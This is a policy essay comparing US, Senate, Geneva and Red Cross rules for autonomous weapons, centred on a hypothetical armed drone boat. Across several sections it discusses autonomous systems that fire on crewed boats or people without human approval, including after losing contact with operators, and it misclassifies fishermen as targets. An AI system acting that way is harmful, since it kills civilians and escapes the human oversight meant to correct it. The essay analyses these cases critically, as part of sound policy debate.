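The Pentagon would probably count a crewed speedboat as materiel. In ordinary military usage, the word means equipment, including ships and aircraft. The Phalanx, the best-known weapon of this type, fires automatically at missiles and high-speed aircraft, and some of those aircraft have pilots. It would not fit the exemption for defending ships if materiel excluded anything with a person inside. Naval law also treats an enemy ship, rather than its crew, as the target.

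On the other hand, the word is apparently meant to keep software from choosing people as targets. Breaking Defense says the exemption covers weapons that target "equipment and not personnel". Classifying a speedboat as hostile is partly a judgment about the people aboard, so counting the boat as equipment follows the rule's wording but defeats much of its purpose.

The exemption is also hard to apply to a fishing boat, which is not military equipment. If "materiel" means any object, a weapon meant to fire on small boats off a civilian port qualifies for the exemption. If it means military equipment, whether a given boat is a permitted target depends on how it is classified, and that classification may be wrong. In either case, the exemption depends on how the navy intends to use the weapon, so one mistaken shot at a trawler would not show that officials should have reviewed the weapon.

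Under the more likely reading, a supervised drone boat that fires at crewed speedboats could enter service without the senior review. Yet it needs that review more than almost any other defensive weapon, because its targets look like civilians and often are. The Pentagon could fix this by excluding small crewed boats from the targets the exemptions cover. This would not affect the Phalanx, which already relies on a person when it fires at surface craft.

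### An overdue revision

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* urged officials to build human control into the weapons rather than argue over definitions.

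The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", but also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. That describes a human on the loop, so a drone boat that fires without approval could meet the requirement as long as an operator could watch and stop it. But if the operator has only a few seconds, they may not be able to intervene until the boat has already fired on a trawler by mistake.

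### The Senate committee's version

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill with its own rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it some content. Under the draft, a weapon must:

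- allow human operators to supervise it and give them enough data to do so;
- include ways to intervene or stop it, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection;
- comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but has no similar ban for other weapons. The committee largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy as far as practicable.

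All three weapons could still be legal. The drone that hunts people would need senior approval and an operator able to watch and stop it, but nobody would have to approve each killing. The drones that reportedly lost contact over the Ukrainian front and then searched for targets would have trouble meeting the requirement that an operator be able to intervene. The draft is less clear about a drone boat that allows supervision when its radio works and fires on its own when it doesn't, because it requires only that a weapon "allow for" supervision, not that somebody supervise it.

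The records and the register may be the most useful additions. If a drone boat killed a fisherman, investigators could see which sensor readings it had relied on, and his family might learn more than Lieutenant White's did. The "logic" of a neural network may be little more than a score, such as a 97% chance that the craft was hostile, but even a score would show whether the navy had set its firing threshold too low. The register of near misses would also record cases where an operator stopped the boat from shooting at a trawler. Over several years, these cases would begin to supply the missing error rates.

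The draft is weaker on testing. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, had a similar aim when he proposed writing the 2023 directive into law. The concern behind such efforts is that autonomous weapons could kill civilians "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain", as Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, is quoted as saying in Small Wars Journal (2026). A law would be harder to weaken than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But after the committee's vote, the full Senate and the House of Representatives still had to agree on a text, and the president had to sign it, before the draft could become law.

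Suppliers can also set their own limits, which led to a dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). A company can argue that it shares responsibility for deaths its product causes, and that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law leaves so much open. The government can answer that voters chose it, not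 the company, to decide how the country fights, and that soldiers need to know their equipment will keep working. Both arguments concern who should decide, not whether a drone boat should fire without human approval. The two sides may also have meant different things by "autonomous weapon", since Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means.

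### The text agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the treaty's expert group agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a future instrument on autonomous weapons.

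The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a few days later in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They describe what an autonomous weapon is and confirm that the law of war applies to it. They require control and human judgment to ensure that its use complies with that law, and specify how people exercise both. People must also be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. They also include measures on responsibility.

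Earlier drafts of the text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that in January the chairman moved this phrase from the part restating existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. By September, American and Turkish diplomats were describing the text as requiring "control and human judgment". The new order may matter because "human" need not apply to "control" in the later phrase, so a government could argue that limits built into the software are a form of control.

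Governments already read the text differently. France told the meeting that the text reaffirms human control over autonomous systems. Italy added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

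The gun on the crewed ship would be allowed under any of these readings. For the drone boat, a navy could say that its officer exercised indirect control by choosing the area, the hours and the kinds of target. A critic could answer that no officer can ensure compliance with the duty of distinction when the software can't tell a fisherman from a bomber. The September text seems to allow both positions. Panama regretted that the text left out ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. A commander would need that practical guidance here.

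Campaigners had also wanted a ban on weapons that target people. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for one because of algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. It also wanted an explicit ban on any weapon that by its nature lacks meaningful human control, or an equivalent standard under another name. The final text apparently does not ban weapons that target people, since campaigners were still complaining in November about the delay. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the last week of the talks, Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations a "valuable framework".

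Other omissions would affect a drone boat more directly. France said the missing elements included legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. A boat's software may change many times, and a single update could make the boat worse at recognising trawlers. Directive 3000.09 is stricter on this point because it requires a new review after a substantial change to the algorithms, at least for weapons that are not exempt.

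The text also ties its requirement for human judgement to the law of armed conflict, so it may give the least guidance on peacetime patrols, where judging people's intentions matters most. The American directive covers the development and use of these weapons generally, so it also applies in peacetime.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a line in the March draft recognising that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The principle is sensible, but hardly anyone proposes to blame the machine. In the Tornado case, at least eight groups of people could have been responsible, and the principle would not have helped a court or a family choose among them.

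### What governments want, and why

The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' text. On the 21st they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, and left open whether it will be legally binding. The legal news service JURIST reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Swiss diplomat who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it diluted.

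The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September its delegation praised the experts' text, asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, and suggested that governments tell one another how they carry out their legal duties. The ethical reason for this position is that autonomous weapons might spare civilians, in which case an early ban could lead to more deaths. Trump's memorandum similarly claims that military AI in general can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Nobody has published error rates that would support this claim or Arkin's argument. A government that believes the claim has a good reason to publish its test results, and could do so in the exchanges the United States proposes.

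Russia also argues that existing law is enough. Its delegate said in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm, that human control is important, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. Navies and armies differ, which is some reason to leave the details to whoever has to answer for the results. But if every government defines control for itself, it is hard to show that any government has broken the rule, and the Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia may have met Russia's own definition.

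A group led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wants a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating one. Austria argued in September that humans must always remain in control and that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The best ethical reason for common rules is probably that the people at risk can't choose whose weapons they encounter. A fisherman in the Gulf may pass boats from five navies in a week. He can't know which of them require a person's approval before firing, so only a minimum standard that binds all five would give him much protection.

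Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues for a treaty on the different ground that existing laws govern human decisions and so don't cover killings in which software picks the target. The Red Cross's reading of the law partly rebuts this, because somebody always decides to switch the weapon on. But existing law doesn't specify how long before the killing that decision may come, or how much the person must know about who will be within range. A treaty could set limits on both, which seems a better reason to want one than the claim that there is no human decision for the law to govern.

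States that favour a treaty also disagree about where to negotiate it. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned that moving them outside the convention would create rival forums and deepen divisions. In the 1990s, governments that lost patience with the need for consensus went outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines. They got a strong treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might create some public pressure on the countries that stayed out, but it would not bind the navies most likely to use armed drone boats in large numbers.

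### The Red Cross's proposal

The Red Cross said in November that it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call to preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has proposed that states ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. The proposal would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons and the area, duration and scale of their use, and would require that a person be able to supervise them and switch them off.

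Two ethical reasons support the proposal. People who cannot protect themselves, including civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, depend on somebody recognizing that they should not be attacked. The Red Cross also thinks that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines threatens human dignity, even when the target is lawful. The dignity argument is disputed, but the concern about surrender and mistaken identity would justify most of the proposal without it.

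| Rule | Gun defending a crewed ship from missiles | Drone boat firing on a crewed speedboat it classes as hostile | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allowed without senior review if an operator supervises it | Probably the same, if it is defending itself or a crewed ship | Allowed only after senior review |
| Senate committee's draft | Allowed if operators can supervise and stop it, and it keeps records | Apparently the same | The same, and senior review |
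| Geneva text (September 2026) | Allowed | Unclear, because states disagree about how much control it requires | Apparently no specific ban |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed within limits on area, time and scale | Not allowed, because a speedboat is not military by nature | Banned |

The Red Cross proposal would still allow a ship's gun to fire autonomously at missiles, so it is less radical than a ban on all autonomous weapons. It differs most from American policy in how it treats speedboats. The proposed rule would have protected the fishermen on the Tharath from an autonomous gun, but not from the frightened sailors who shot at them.

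The rule would sometimes stop a drone boat from firing at a real threat. Suppose an enemy fills an ordinary civilian speedboat with explosives and steers it by remote control towards the supply ship. Although nobody is aboard, a drone boat that had lost its link would have to let the speedboat pass, because it is not military by nature. A better rule might make an exception for boats known to be empty. But the software would have to tell, at night and from a distance, that a boat was empty, and a navy that overestimated its cameras would soon be using the exception to fire on boats with people aboard.

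### If the other side fires first

Many military planners fear that limits on autonomous fire will favour whoever ignores them. If a navy's boats wait thirty seconds for an operator and the enemy's boats fire within two seconds, the navy will usually lose its boats, and perhaps the sailors who depended on them. On this view, a government that insists on human approval endangers its own people for a principle that its enemy doesn't share. Trump appeals to this fear in his memorandum when he accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Congressional Research Service also links American interest in autonomous weapons to competitors' choices.

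A thirty-second delay is dangerous, but less so than it seems if the operator can start early. Suppose two drone boats approach each other at 40 knots each, with guns that can hit at 1 km. They close at about 41 metres a second, so if each detects the other at 5 km, 97 seconds pass before either gun is in range. An operator could examine the target and approve the attack in that time, and the boat could fire as soon as the enemy came within range. Human approval causes a delay only when the enemy appears at close range or when there are too many targets. With 20 boats approaching at once, one operator would have about five seconds for each.

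The argument also supports less autonomy than its advocates sometimes want, because the enemy boats that react in two seconds are machines. A navy could let its own boats fire without human approval at objects that are firing on them, or at a known type of enemy drone boat, and still require approval for anything that might have people aboard. The navy would still be at some disadvantage, because the enemy could put crews on some of its boats or disguise its drones as fishing vessels. But if a drone boat waited too long in such a case, the navy would lose only that boat, unless it was guarding somebody.

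Split-second firing creates another danger when both sides' boats can do it. If the two navies' boats met 100 times a day during a tense 30-day month, and each encounter carried a 1 in 10,000 chance that one boat's software would wrongly open fire, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If the other boat waited for a person to decide how to respond, that person could judge that the gunfire was an accident. But if it fired back within two seconds, the navies might be in a battle before anyone ashore had seen what happened. Human crews also open fire by mistake, but they rarely all do it within seconds of each other.

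Each navy may want faster boats whatever the other does, even though both would be safer if all their boats waited for human approval before firing. That is a reason to seek an agreement, but compliance would be hard to check. A boat that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a navy could switch modes with a software update. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 without any system of inspection, but few armies thought they needed those lasers to win. Navies will be much less willing to give up an advantage in speed when they can't check that others have done the same.

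Governments could begin by agreeing to limits that others can observe, such as keeping autonomous boats out of busy shipping lanes or having them announce themselves by radio. Fishermen and rival navies would notice violations. These limits would not stop an enemy from firing first in a war between fleets, where the fear of being too slow remains a serious argument for autonomous fire at warships and machines.

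The argument is much weaker off a civilian coast, because most people within range belong to neither side. A navy still has a duty to spare civilians even if its enemy violates that duty. If one navy's boats fire on anything that approaches too fast, they already endanger local fishermen, and a second navy that adopts the same rule adds to that danger.
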